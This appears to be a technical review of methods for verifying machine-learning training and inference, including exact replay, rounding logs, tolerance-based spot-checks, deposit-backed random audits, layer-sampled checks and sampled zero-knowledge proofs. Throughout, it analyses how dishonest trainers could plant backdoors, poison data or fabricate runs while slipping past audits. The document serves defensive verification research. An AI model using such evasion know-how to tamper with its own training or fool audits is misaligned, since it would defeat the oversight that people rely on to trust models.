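Deterministic settings in common software make a machine repeat its own results, but don't make those results match another machine's. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang and Deng, 2026) observes that even two deterministic implementations of the same GPU routine don't produce bitwise identical results. Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on three types of GPU with the same seed, data order and deterministic settings. The three models had similar accuracies, between 89.9 and 90.7 percent, but gave clearly different scores to the same image.

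A verifier can either tolerate such differences or get rid of them. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking neural network computations in general, tolerates them within error limits set separately for each type of operation. The limits combine theoretical bounds on rounding error with measured errors. If the parties disagree about a result, they narrow the dispute down to a single operation and check that one. Tolerating differences lets the trainer keep using fast, ordinary GPU software, but a change small enough to stay within the limits would still pass.

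### Recording the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues wanted to make the rerun match exactly, even on a different type of GPU. In their method, both parties compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round the output of each layer to 32 bits. Results from different GPUs differ only in the last few digits of the 64-bit numbers, so rounding almost always removes the difference. Rounding fails when a value lies close to the halfway point between two 32-bit numbers, and one such failure can make the two runs diverge.

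Rounding to whole numbers gives a simple example of the problem. Suppose the trainer's GPU computes 2.5001 and the verifier's computes 2.4999. The trainer rounds to 3 and the verifier to 2. If the trainer has logged "up", the verifier can also round up and get 3. But copying the trainer's direction can cause an error when the values are close to a whole number. If the trainer computes 2.0001 and the verifier 1.9999, both round to 2, the trainer by going down and the verifier by going up. A verifier who copied "down" would get 1. The trainer therefore records a direction only for values near a halfway point and marks all others as "ignore".

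Srivastava and colleagues tested this log by training ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) from scratch and fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 (117 million). With the log, the runs matched exactly for every pairing of three Nvidia GPU types. Rounding without the log was not enough to make them match exactly.

Exact agreement lets the parties compare hashes instead of whole sets of weights. Jia and colleagues had ruled out this kind of comparison for Proof-of-Learning, because the slightest rounding difference produces a completely different hash. Srivastava and colleagues use it to settle disputes in the following way:

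1. The trainer commits to a Merkle root over hashes of all the checkpoints.
2. If a client becomes suspicious, a verifier repeats the whole training run with the rounding log and builds a second Merkle tree.
3. If the two roots match, the verifier accepts the run.
4. If they differ, the parties compare hashes one level down to see which half of the run contains the first disagreement, then do the same within that half, and so on.
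5. The search ends at two consecutive checkpoints, where the parties agree on the first and disagree on the second. A judge reruns only the steps between them to see who is wrong.

For a million checkpoints, the search takes about 20 rounds. It reliably finds a single false step because the verifier has an honest run to compare with the record, whereas random sampling would almost certainly miss it. But the verifier must supply the compute for that run. The search reduces the judge's work, and the scheme as a whole uses little compute only if clients rarely ask for an audit. In principle, a verifier could also use the log for spot-checks by rerunning a few random segments and demanding an exact match.

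Srivastava and colleagues measured these costs with a prototype that they had not optimised:

| Cost per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Time for the trainer | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time for the verifier | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Size of the compressed log | 91–96 MB | 18–20 MB |

They also list slower higher-precision arithmetic as a drawback, but consider storage the main limitation. Their ResNet-50 run took about 78,000 steps, so its log would fill more than 7 terabytes, although the model's weights take up only about 92 megabytes. For GPT-2, the log compares better with saving the weights, which they say would take 2.78 gigabytes per step. Almost all of the log goes unused, since the ResNet-50 verifier needed only about 25 corrections per step out of some 456 million entries, and none with coarser rounding. A way to predict which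 values will need correcting would make the log much smaller.

The method is still far faster than a zero-knowledge proof. For one training iteration of the image classifier VGG-11, Srivastava and colleagues needed 6 seconds, compared with 22 minutes for a cryptographic system they cite. But unlike the proof, the method requires a trusted third party, because the verifier must see the weights and the data.

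The log also gives the trainer some freedom to cheat. At every close call, the trainer can choose the rounding direction that suits them, and the verifier will follow it. With n close calls, the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ models that would all pass, which is a vast number over a whole run. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a trainer still couldn't use this freedom to plant a backdoor of their choice. All of these models come from the declared data and settings, and rounding differences changed the model much less than reshuffling the data did. They leave a full analysis of this attack to future work.

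### Exact replay without a log

Fixing the order of operations in advance also gives an exact match. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a software library that rewrites common machine learning operations so that they add numbers in the same order on any hardware. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, used RepOps to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. They published the training data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and compare the result bit for bit.

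No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues ask many people to certify individual steps until they have covered all of it. They want full coverage because a trainer can plant a backdoor with only a few data points, which a check of randomly chosen steps could miss. But this kind of audit depends on publishing everything, and exact replay slows training down. Rhyner and colleagues report that it takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary BF16 training.

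Their own system, CertiSum, is much faster because it exploits the 4-bit format. The products of 4-bit numbers have so few digits that the chip can often add them in 32-bit arithmetic without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. In their tests, 99.2 percent of matrix multiplication outputs fitted within the 24 binary digits available. CertiSum quickly tests which results are certain to be exact and recomputes the others with slower, exact arithmetic. For attention and most of the weight gradients, where the quick test rarely succeeds, it uses exact arithmetic from the start.

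In runs of 200 steps, Qwen3-8B went through identical training states on AMD and Nvidia chips. Across three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, CertiSum increased the time per step over ordinary 4-bit training by 12 to 61 percent for larger inputs and by up to 77 percent for smaller ones. The runs were very short, but the result suggests that a trainer who already uses 4-bit arithmetic could make the training of large models exactly repeatable while adding less time than a second run would take.

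### SciCheck

Most spot-checks still need a tolerance, and *SciCheck* (November 2026) has the most direct measurements of how well they work. In this framework, one scientist trains a model and another verifies it. The trainer first posts a fixed description of the data, architecture and training procedure. The verifier then trains a reference model from the same description and uses it to judge the trainer's run in two ways. A statistical check looks for anomalies in measurements that the trainer reports for each batch, such as gradient size, and a spot-check re-executes randomly chosen segments of the run.

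Nguyen and colleagues tested *SciCheck* on three kinds of small neural network. One separated signals from background in particle physics data, one told cats from dogs, and one compressed and reconstructed images of handwritten digits. Each came in three sizes, from about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Acting as the trainer, they carried out 2,700 training runs, some honest and some malicious. The main experiment used 1,620 of these runs, and the other 1,080 were for control experiments that changed only how the verifier trained the reference model.

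The malicious trainers used three attacks, each at strengths of 10, 30 and 50 percent. They flipped the signs of randomly chosen gradient entries, corrupted part of the training data, or stopped training early and fabricated the rest of the record. In the third attack, the trainer committed the last genuine checkpoint again for every missing step.

For each spot-check, the verifier reran 10 segments of 50 steps. Let w be the weights at the start of a segment, w′ the weights that the trainer recorded at its end, and ŵ the weights that the verifier got by rerunning it. The error is

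e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

The error is the distance between the two end points, divided by how far the weights moved in the rerun. It is 0 for an exact match and 1 for a fully fabricated segment, where w′ is the same as w. To set the tolerance, the verifier reran segments of their own reference run and multiplied the largest error by ten, with a minimum of 0.0001.

The spot-check caught every run with flipped gradients or corrupted data, because those attacks affected every segment. A fabricated run could pass if the draws missed the fabricated part. The predicted upper limit for this is (1 − s)¹⁰, where s is the fabricated share. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with 45 runs per architecture at each strength:

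| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted to pass, at most | Measured across the three architectures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The largest gap came from the cat-and-dog classifier, where 22 of the 45 runs with 10 percent fabrication passed. Nguyen and colleagues traced these 22 runs and found that in 21 of them, none of the ten draws had landed on a fabricated segment. The exact formula gives a 30 percent chance of this per run, but it happened in 47 percent of the 45 runs. If the draws were independent, the verifier was unusually unlucky, because that many misses would occur only a little more than 1 percent of the time.

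In the remaining run, one draw landed on the segment in which training stopped, where the first 35 of the 50 steps were genuine. The run still passed because the segment's error was 0.58, within that verifier's tolerance of 0.65. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that any segment with fabricated steps will fail.

The statistical check added little. Flipping signs leaves the size of each gradient entry unchanged but pulls the average toward zero. If a trainer flips a share s of the entries, a measure of how consistent the gradient's direction is falls to (1 − 2s)² of its value in an honest run, which is 64 percent for s = 0.1 and 16 percent for s = 0.3. The check rejected runs that fell below 40 percent of the verifier's own level, so it caught the stronger sign flips but missed most of the weak ones. It was nearly useless against fabricated runs, because the trainer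 replaced the missing measurements with slightly altered copies of genuine ones. None of the statistical detectors did much better than chance at distinguishing these runs from honest ones. A trainer could also submit measurements from a different, honest run.

*SciCheck* rarely rejected honest runs. It rejected none for two of the architectures and 4.4 percent for the cat-and-dog classifier. The spot-check caused some of these rejections because the GPU routines for that network weren't exactly repeatable and the tolerance depended on a single reference run.

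If a trainer tampers with only one segment, for example to plant a backdoor, the spot-check rarely finds it. The detection rate is 12 percent for the cat-and-dog classifier, whose runs had 83 segments, and 1.5 percent for the physics network, whose runs had about 660.

*SciCheck*'s full verification also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because it includes a reference run that is itself a full training run. Rerunning the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. For the mid-sized physics network, retraining took 24.8 seconds, the full verification 51.6 and the spot-check 0.38. Retraining alone wouldn't verify the original run, since two honest runs from different starting weights give different models. The reference run is used to set a tolerance for rounding noise, so a verifier who could replay segments exactly wouldn't need it.

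### What small models can and cannot show

The *SciCheck* experiments show that the sampling formula roughly predicts what happens when a verifier reruns real training code, and that the tolerance can let a false segment through. They are weaker evidence about determined cheats, because Nguyen and colleagues tested only one way of fabricating a run. That method leaves the weights frozen, so it is easy to recognise once the verifier samples a fabricated segment. The experiments did not include logs designed to pass re-execution, like those used in later attacks on Proof-of-Learning.

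The results also don't show how much noise to expect in a large run. The networks tested had at most 500,000 parameters, and even at that size the tolerance for the cat-and-dog classifier ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's reference run. At 0.84, a segment could pass even if its recorded end point was off by 84 percent of the distance the weights had moved. Large language models use narrower number formats and split each step across many GPUs, and both add sources of noise that these tests didn't include. Nobody is likely to train a second frontier model just to set the tolerance, so a verifier at that scale would need exact replay or some other way to estimate the noise.

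## Random audits backed by a financial penalty

A verifier who reruns 5 percent of a run's segments will miss a single false one 19 times out of 20. Such a weak check can still keep a trainer honest if being caught costs much more than cheating could gain. Suppose that undetected cheating brings a gain G, detected cheating brings a loss Λ, and the detection probability is p. Cheating then loses money on average when

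(1 − p)·G < p·Λ, or Λ/G > (1 − p)/p

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies this condition to a fine-tuning run of 200 steps with 10 random checks. If one step is false, the detection probability is 5 percent and the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain. If ten steps are false, the probability is 41 percent and a penalty of 1.45 times the gain is enough. The researchers built and tested the audit, but did not set up deposits or measure whether penalties deter anyone.

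The idea comes from the economics of crime, particularly Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which implies that a government can save on policing by catching fewer offenders and punishing each one more heavily. Andreoni points out that such models treat the chance of conviction and the size of the fine as independent choices, and that they do not explain why real penalties rise with the severity of the crime instead of being as high as possible for every offence.

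The penalty for failing a training audit is limited partly by what the trainer can pay. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, note that an infinite penalty would make the problem trivial but would require the trainer to deposit an infinite sum in advance. Another reason to limit the penalty is that rounding noise can make an honest trainer fail an audit, and a larger penalty makes that failure more expensive.

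### How OVIG works

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, combine random re-execution with a deposit. Their protocol is meant for clients who pay an outside company to fine-tune an existing model. It is "optimistic", which means that the client accepts the result unless a random check fails. It has four stages:

1. The client publishes the task, including the starting model, dataset, order of the batches, random seeds, optimizer settings and segment length. The client also publishes a boundary for how far a rerun may differ from the record.
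2. The trainer puts down a deposit, trains the model and saves a checkpoint at the end of every segment. The trainer then commits to the checkpoints and the final model by posting Merkle roots on a blockchain.
3. Public randomness that did not exist before the commitment selects a share of the segments. Each member of a committee reruns all of them.
4. If a majority of the committee accepts every selected segment, the trainer receives the payment and gets the deposit back. If not, the trainer loses the payment and some or all of the deposit.

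Neighbouring segments share a checkpoint, and the first and last checkpoints must match the declared starting model and the delivered one.

The boundary replaces exact replay. To set it, the client or a delegate trains honestly for a short time and reruns those segments on several types of GPU. After each rerun, they compute the gradient on the same batch of data with the original weights and with the rerun weights. They record the differences between the two gradients as a profile of percentiles, such as the values that 50 and 90 percent of the differences fall below. The boundary is the profile of the largest honest differences, multiplied by three as a safety margin. During an audit, the committee makes the same comparison using the trainer's checkpoint and rejects the segment if its profile exceeds the boundary at any percentile.

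Proof-of-Learning instead reduces the difference between two sets of weights to a single distance. A change confined to a few weights can be lost in that total but still shows up in the highest percentiles. Unlike the distance, gradients also indicate how much a change in the weights affects the training objective.

### What the tests found

Su and colleagues calibrated the boundary on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They tested it on the language models Qwen3-4B and BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. When the training configuration stayed fixed, the boundary rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of honest steps, even without the safety factor. They also reused boundaries, with the safety factor, after changing the dataset, the input length, the layers being trained or the verifier's GPU. The highest rejection rate for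 honest steps was 1.1 percent, when they applied a boundary calibrated on mathematics problems to general instructions. The rate was at most 0.1 percent after every other change.

The dishonest trainers in the main tests dropped a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, computed in a lower precision than declared, or altered the input data. OVIG rejected every falsified segment it examined, at lengths from 1 to 4,000 steps. For single steps, the average differences were about 700 to more than two million times the boundary. These were crude deviations, so Su and colleagues also tested a trainer who knows the boundary and makes the largest targeted change that would still pass. This trainer changed none of the chosen predictions while staying within the boundary, compared with 86 percent on Qwen3-4B and all of them on BERT and ResNet when the boundary was removed.

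The adaptive test is stronger evidence than a test with careless cheats, but its main version lasted only 100 steps. OVIG judges every segment separately and, unlike the protocol of Ge and colleagues, sets no limit on the running total of tolerated differences. The test does not show whether tiny permitted changes could add up over a much longer run. Su and colleagues also exclude attacks on the optimizer state.

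They estimated the computation and storage needed for a run of one million steps with a committee of five, updating a single 24.9-million-parameter weight matrix of Qwen3-4B. With segments of 2,000 steps and an audit share of 5 percent, verification adds 14.3 percent to the computation, not counting the initial calibration. The trainer stores 46 gigabytes of checkpoints, compared with about 91 terabytes if it saved one at every step. By their estimate, the rounding log of Srivastava and colleagues would need more than a thousand times as much storage in the same setting. Training a whole model would make each checkpoint far larger.

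### When honesty pays

Let R be the payment for the job, L the amount the trainer loses from the deposit after a failed audit, and C the cost of honest training. A cheating run costs C′ and brings a private gain V if nobody notices, such as the value of a hidden backdoor. The audit detects the cheating with probability p and wrongly rejects an honest run with probability η. The expected payoffs are

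honest: (1 − η)·R − C − η·L

cheating: (1 − p)·(R + V) − C′ − p·L

Subtracting the second from the first shows that honesty pays better when

(p − η)·(R + L) > (C − C′) + (1 − p)·V

The left-hand side is the extra risk of failing the audit multiplied by the money at stake. The right-hand side is the saved training cost plus the expected private gain. Solving for the deposit gives

L > [(C − C′) + (1 − p)·V] / (p − η) − R

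If p is small, halving it roughly doubles the deposit. The figures that Su and colleagues report for the million-step run, which has 500 segments, follow this pattern:

| Audit share | Segments rerun | Added computation | Required deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 3.1% | $2,436 |
| 5% | 25 | 14.3% | $493 |
| 10% | 50 | 28.4% | $256 |
| 15% | 75 | 42.4% | $181 |

Each deposit equals, to within a dollar, $24.34 divided by the audit share, plus the committee's costs, which rise from about $1 to $19. The $24.34 is close to the price of renting a GPU for the whole run. The deposits therefore seem to be calculated for a trainer who saves nearly the entire cost of training, gains nothing else, and is only as likely to be caught as someone who falsified a single segment.

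No real trainer fits that description. A trainer who fakes the entire run will fail the first check. One who skips a single segment out of 500 saves about 5 cents but, if 5 percent of segments are audited, faces an expected loss of more than a dollar, even without counting the deposit. The threat of not being paid is enough to deter a trainer who only wants to save on computing, so the deposit is hardly necessary.

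Zhao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for training jobs on a blockchain. They show that a trainer paid somewhat more than the cost of the work has no reason to cheat, even without a penalty, if the number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of segments. With a penalty comparable to the payment, a constant number of checks is enough, however long the run. For example, suppose the payment is twice the training cost and the penalty equals the payment. A trainer who fakes a tenth of the run saves a twentieth of the payment. A single random check has a one-in-ten chance of catching the trainer, who would then lose the payment and also pay the penalty. The expected loss is a fifth of the payment, four times the saving.

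Private gain is a harder problem because it need not grow with the number of false segments. Suppose a trainer can plant a backdoor in one segment, the audit share is 5 percent, η is 0.5 percent and the payment just covers the training cost. The $493 deposit then deters the trainer only if the backdoor is worth less than about $24. Deterring a $10,000 backdoor would take a deposit of about $211,000. If the same backdoor required 50 false segments, the audit would catch it about 93 percent of the time, and a deposit of about $700 would be enough. The deposit needed therefore depends on the smallest amount of tampering that achieves the trainer's goal.

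A large deposit also puts honest trainers at risk. Su and colleagues assume that an honest run fails the audit 0.5 percent of the time. At a 1 percent audit share, an honest trainer therefore loses about $12 on average, half the price of the training. Their reported deposits also seem to leave out this failure rate, η. Subtracting η from p, as their formula requires, would double the first deposit to about $4,870. This is a pessimistic estimate, because a cheating trainer can also fail by accident.

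The 0.5 percent may be too low for a boundary reused on new data. The measured rejection rates apply to single segments, and an audit at a 5 percent share opens 25 of them. If each has a 1.1 percent chance of wrongful rejection, an honest trainer fails about 24 percent of audits and loses about $119 of the deposit on average. The job itself costs $24, so no sensible trainer would accept those terms. At 0.1 percent per segment, the failure rate would be about 2.5 percent.

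Other systems take penalties from deposits. *EigenAI* (2026), which checks the answers of finished models, uses the simple condition from the start of this section. *SEDULity* (2025) applies a similar calculation to training on a blockchain and sets the penalty as a multiple of the payment.

### Verifiers who don't verify

The calculation assumes that the committee actually checks. Zhao and colleagues describe the verifier's dilemma. If penalties work, no rational trainer cheats. A rational verifier then has no reason to spend computing time on checks that never find anything, so it reports success without checking. Once verifiers stop checking, trainers can cheat again. Zhao and colleagues prove that if verifiers report only "success" or "fail" and checking costs anything, no payment rule can produce a stable outcome in which everyone is honest all the time.

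One remedy is to give verifiers something to find. The trainer runs a random share of the segments with different random seeds, chosen from a permitted set, and secretly commits to which segments those are. Verifiers earn a reward for each one they identify and a penalty for each wrong report, so they can't expect to profit from guessing. The training remains valid because the alternative seeds are as good as the usual ones. The scheme still needs most verifiers to be honest to settle disagreements. OVIG pays its committee enough to cover the cost of the work but assumes an honest majority. In a committee of five, three members who are lazy or bribed could approve anything.

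Higher penalties may even make verifiers less careful. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a game theory result about inspectors who choose how often to check. A larger penalty leads them to check less, while the rate of violations depends only on the inspectors' own costs and rewards. In laboratory experiments, inspections did fall as penalties rose, but offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts. Fixing the audit share in advance, as OVIG does, avoids this problem only if someone makes sure the reruns happen.

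### Cloud providers, frontier laboratories and states

The argument fits a cloud provider best. The provider wants to make money, a contract can require a deposit, and a court or an escrow service can enforce it. The client can also check the work directly, but a client who alone decides whether the audit failed has a reason to reject good work and keep the money. The gain from skipping computation can't exceed the cost of the job, but a backdoor in a bank's model could be worth far more, and the person who plants it may not be the one who pays the penalty. Zhao and colleagues mention an intern at ByteDance who attacked the company's training of a language model. The threat of losing an employer's deposit might not deter such an attacker.

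A frontier laboratory trains models for itself, so no client can withhold payment, and the penalty has to come from the law. In the European Union, fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* includes supplying misleading information among the grounds for a fine. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. A 5 percent chance of detection would then deter cheating worth up to about €16 million, while deterring a gain of €100 million would take a chance above 25 percent. These figures assume that the Commission would impose the maximum. Before it can impose a fine, it must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, which a mismatch in a rerun would not prove by itself.

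New York's penalties are much smaller. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, lawmakers cut these caps from $10 million and $30 million, and the law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If a violation has a 5 percent chance of being detected, a $1 million penalty deters it only when the developer would gain less than about $53,000.

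A laboratory may fear exposure more than a fine, since it could lose customers or face stricter rules. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) assumes a trainer who breaks the rules only when they can still appear compliant. Such a trainer might be deterred by even a modest chance of detection, but nobody has measured how much a laboratory would pay to avoid exposure. An OVIG-style committee would need access to the weights and training data, because the protocol does not keep them private during an audit.

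No court can reliably seize a state's deposit, and a state's gain from cheating may be a military or economic lead with no clear upper limit. Baker and colleagues list enforcement as a separate challenge for international agreements. They add that a rational violator would try to evade whichever check is least likely to catch them, so a strict audit of declared runs deters little if training in a hidden data center is safer. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify such agreements, leaves open what response would be needed to deter violations.

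Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause frontier development. If one secretly resumes, the other can respond by restarting its own program. In an illustrative example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected and 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and restarts. Cheating no longer raises a country's expected payoff once the detection probability reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. But a country that cheats anyway at that threshold still succeeds 68 percent of the time. A client can absorb the occasional bad fine-tuning job, but a state may be unwilling to accept those odds when the result could be a lasting disadvantage.

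The penalty in Gan's model also works only if detection comes early enough. At the start of the agreement, a country that trails by six months would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. Two years later it would need less than six, because both sides keep adding computing power. Detection therefore has to keep getting faster, and after about 19 months in the example, the monitoring required costs more than the agreement is worth. An audit like OVIG's, which selects segments only after a run has ended, might find a violation too late for restarting to help.

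## Checking selected layers instead of the whole network

A verifier has to load the whole model to rerun even one training step. If the trainer won't share the weights, the verifier may have to work inside a trusted execution environment on the trainer's own machines, where memory is scarce. Jin and colleagues used one with 16 gigabytes of memory. In a 16-bit format, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up all of that, leaving no room for gradients or optimizer state. Checking a few layers at a time avoids this limit and makes each check smaller.

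### Replaying one group of layers

A network's layers run in sequence. In the forward pass, each layer receives numbers called activations from the layer below and passes new ones to the layer above. In the backward pass, each layer receives a gradient from the layer above, which describes how a small change in the layer's output would affect the loss. The layer uses this gradient to compute the gradient for its own weights and the gradient it passes to the layer below.

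Consider layers 5 to 8 of a 32-layer model during one training step. Their share of the step depends on only four things:

- the activations arriving from layer 4;
- the gradient arriving from layer 9;
- their own weights;
- their own optimizer state.

A verifier can use these to compute everything the four layers produce: the activations for layer 9, the gradient for layer 4, and the new weights and optimizer state. The verifier doesn't need to load the other 28 layers from disk.

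The trainer records the values that cross each boundary between groups of layers and commits to their hashes. To check a group, the verifier loads its recorded inputs, recomputes its outputs and compares them with the recorded outputs. Neighbouring groups share a single record of each boundary, so if every group passes, the whole step is correct.

AFTUNE (March 2026), the system that Jin and colleagues built on this idea, divides a fine-tuning run into blocks, each covering a few consecutive layers over a few consecutive steps. The trainer records activations and gradients at the block's upper and lower edges for every step, but records weights and optimizer state only when the block starts and ends. After the trainer has committed to everything, the client picks blocks at random. A trusted execution environment on the trainer's side replays them and reports only whether they passed, so the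 client never sees the weights.

The trainer computes all the hashes, so the client needs some other reason to trust a block's inputs. The activations come from the block below, the gradients from the block above, and the weights from the block covering the previous steps, so trust in these inputs depends on those blocks being correct. This chain leads back to the training inputs and target outputs, which the client supplies, and to the starting weights. The trainer must publish a commitment to those weights before any contract exists, when there is no particular client to attack. A sampled check tests only one link in this chain, so the neighbours of a false block can all pass.

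### Time and storage

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on 2,048 examples each, using blocks of different sizes:

| Model | Layers × steps per block | Added training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
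| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |

As with longer segments, larger blocks mean less work and storage for the trainer but slower and less exact checks.

These figures are for stochastic gradient descent, a simple optimizer that needs little or no stored state. With AdamW, the 4 × 8 setting for Llama added 33 percent to the training time and took 207 gigabytes of storage. Qwen3-14B with AdamW did not fit in the GPU's memory. Storage also grows with the length of the run. Jin and colleagues describe a client who pays for three epochs on 100,000 examples. If those examples were as long as the ones in the test, the Llama records would fill about 21 terabytes with stochastic gradient descent and 30 with AdamW.

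The checks are slow because they run on ordinary processors. In the 4 × 8 setting, the Llama run has about 130 blocks. Fine-tuning took 63 seconds without AFTUNE. Checking every block in turn would take about 1.7 hours, roughly 100 times as long, while checking a 5 percent sample of seven blocks takes about six minutes. Several environments can check different blocks at once, and the GPUs remain free for other work. Training entirely inside a trusted execution environment is also slow, taking 31 times as long for ViT-Large, a small image model.

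### What a sample of blocks catches

Jin and colleagues calculated detection probabilities for the Llama run, assuming that a trainer falsifies as few blocks as each kind of cheating allows. These are results for the 4 × 8 setting:

| Cheating | Blocks checked | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping half of the steps | 5%, chosen uniformly | 99.3% |
| Skipping a quarter of the steps | 5%, chosen uniformly | 87.3% |
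| Poisoning 10% of the data | 20%, chosen uniformly | 35.9% |
| Poisoning 10% of the data | 10%, input blocks only | 97.8% |
| Replacing all layers at one step | 20%, chosen uniformly | 87.3% |
| Changing 10% of the parameters | 50%, chosen uniformly | 50.0% |

Skipped steps are easy to catch because they falsify the blocks of every layer group, while poisoned data falsifies only the input blocks, which contain the lowest layers. Ten percent of the examples fill 13 batches, and a careful trainer can fit them into two input blocks out of about 130.

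A client who mainly fears poisoned data can concentrate on the input blocks. The 10 percent in the table appears to mean 10 percent of all blocks, or 13 checks. Checking 13 of the run's 16 input blocks would find the poison about 97.5 percent of the time, which is close to the reported figure. Checking 10 percent of the input blocks alone would mean one or two checks, which would find it less than a quarter of the time. The client therefore checks most of the input blocks, but makes half as many checks as a uniform sample needs to find the poison 35.9 percent of the time.

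Checking a smaller share of the input blocks is enough when the poisoned examples fill more of them. Jin and colleagues cite a published backdoor attack that used 1,401 poisoned examples, which fill at least 22 input blocks of four steps each. Checking 10 percent of the input blocks would catch this attack 90 percent of the time.

Targeted sampling works only if the cheating happens in the layers the client checks. A trainer could use the client's inputs but change the target outputs, which would falsify the blocks at the top of the network, where the loss is computed from those targets. A trainer who edits weights directly can choose any layer. In the last row of the table, the altered parameters all fit in one block, so checking half the blocks finds them half the time.

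Checking one layer group instead of rerunning whole steps saves work only against some kinds of cheating. The Llama model has eight groups of four layers, so checking one group takes about an eighth of the work of checking all eight over the same steps. If the trainer skipped those steps, checking any one group would reveal it. If the trainer altered only one group, checking one at random over those steps has a one-in-eight chance of finding the change, which cancels out the saving.

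### Why commitments don't prove that training happened

Jin and colleagues say that when a trainer cuts epochs or returns the base model, the existence of commitments "already proves that training occurred". This doesn't follow, because a hash matches whatever data the trainer hashed. A trainer who skips a quarter of the steps can copy activations and gradients from earlier steps, add a little noise, save the results as the missing records and hash them. The data will then match the hashes when the client opens one of these blocks. The hash check alone catches only a trainer who published hashes without having matching data. Lim and Yong note the same limit for records of inference in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026).

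The remark is wrong about commitments, but the error doesn't break the protocol, because AFTUNE recomputes every block it samples. The error does affect the false alarm rate, which Jin and colleagues put at zero for skipped steps because they expect mismatched hashes to expose the fabrication. If a trainer hashes invented data, though, the client has to compare recomputed numbers with recorded ones and allow for rounding.

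Tests by Jin and colleagues suggest that a sudden attack on the weights is unlikely to fit within this tolerance. The smallest weight changes that planted a backdoor or flipped a chosen answer were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors of 16-bit training. But the researchers tested only changes made all at once, not small changes that add up over many training steps. Lim and Yong cite a construction by Zamir in which small deviations at each layer, all within tolerance, together steer a network's final output. Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32-bit arithmetic for checking a finished model's answers, because some harmful changes to activations were no larger than 16-bit rounding errors.

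### Sampled proofs of a model's answers

A zero-knowledge proof can take the place of the replay inside a trusted environment. So far, researchers have combined these proofs with layer sampling mainly for inference, where the weights stay fixed.

Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, gives each layer its own proof and links the layers through commitments to the activations between them. Suppose the provider has tampered with at least one of a model's L separately provable layers, and an auditor checks a random set of S layers. The detection probability is at least

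S/L for one answer, and 1 − (1 − S/L)ʳ for r independently audited answers

Checking 3 of 12 layers gives a 25 percent chance of detecting a tampered layer in one answer, and a 94 percent chance of detecting at least one across ten answers if the provider tampers with all ten. As in any spot-check, the provider must commit to all the activations before learning which layers will be checked.

Wang also suggests checking the layers to which the model's output is most sensitive. Across three models, choosing half of the layers this way covered an average of 9.6 percentage points more of the total sensitivity than choosing at random. But a provider who can predict which layers rank as most sensitive will tamper with low-ranked ones. Wang therefore presents the method as a way to save effort, provided that the selection is secret or a weaker guarantee is acceptable. Wang also tested the ranking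 against random noise, which may be a poor guide to where a deliberate change would do most harm.

Lim and Yong measured how much time sampling saves. Their protocol splits the computation of an answer into chunks, each roughly half a layer, and commits to the activations at every boundary. It then proves a random selection of chunks, plus the two that contain the prompt and the answer. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, has 47 chunks, which leaves 45 to sample from. The last column below follows from dividing the number sampled by 45:

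| Random chunks proved | Time, as a share of proving all 47 | Chance of catching one false chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 13% | 4% |
| 5 | 22% | 11% |
| 10 | 26% | 22% |
| 45 | 100% | 100% |

With five random chunks, the provider proves 7 of the 47 chunks in 22 percent of the full proving time, but a single false chunk still goes undetected eight times out of nine. The times come from one run per setting, and the chunks differ in size, so the exact time ratios would vary depending on which chunks are drawn.

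A cheating provider may not be able to falsify only one chunk. Altering one boundary value falsifies both the chunk that should have produced it and the chunk that uses it. To leave only one false chunk, the provider must recompute everything after the altered value. Running a different model would falsify far more chunks, so a small sample would probably include one.

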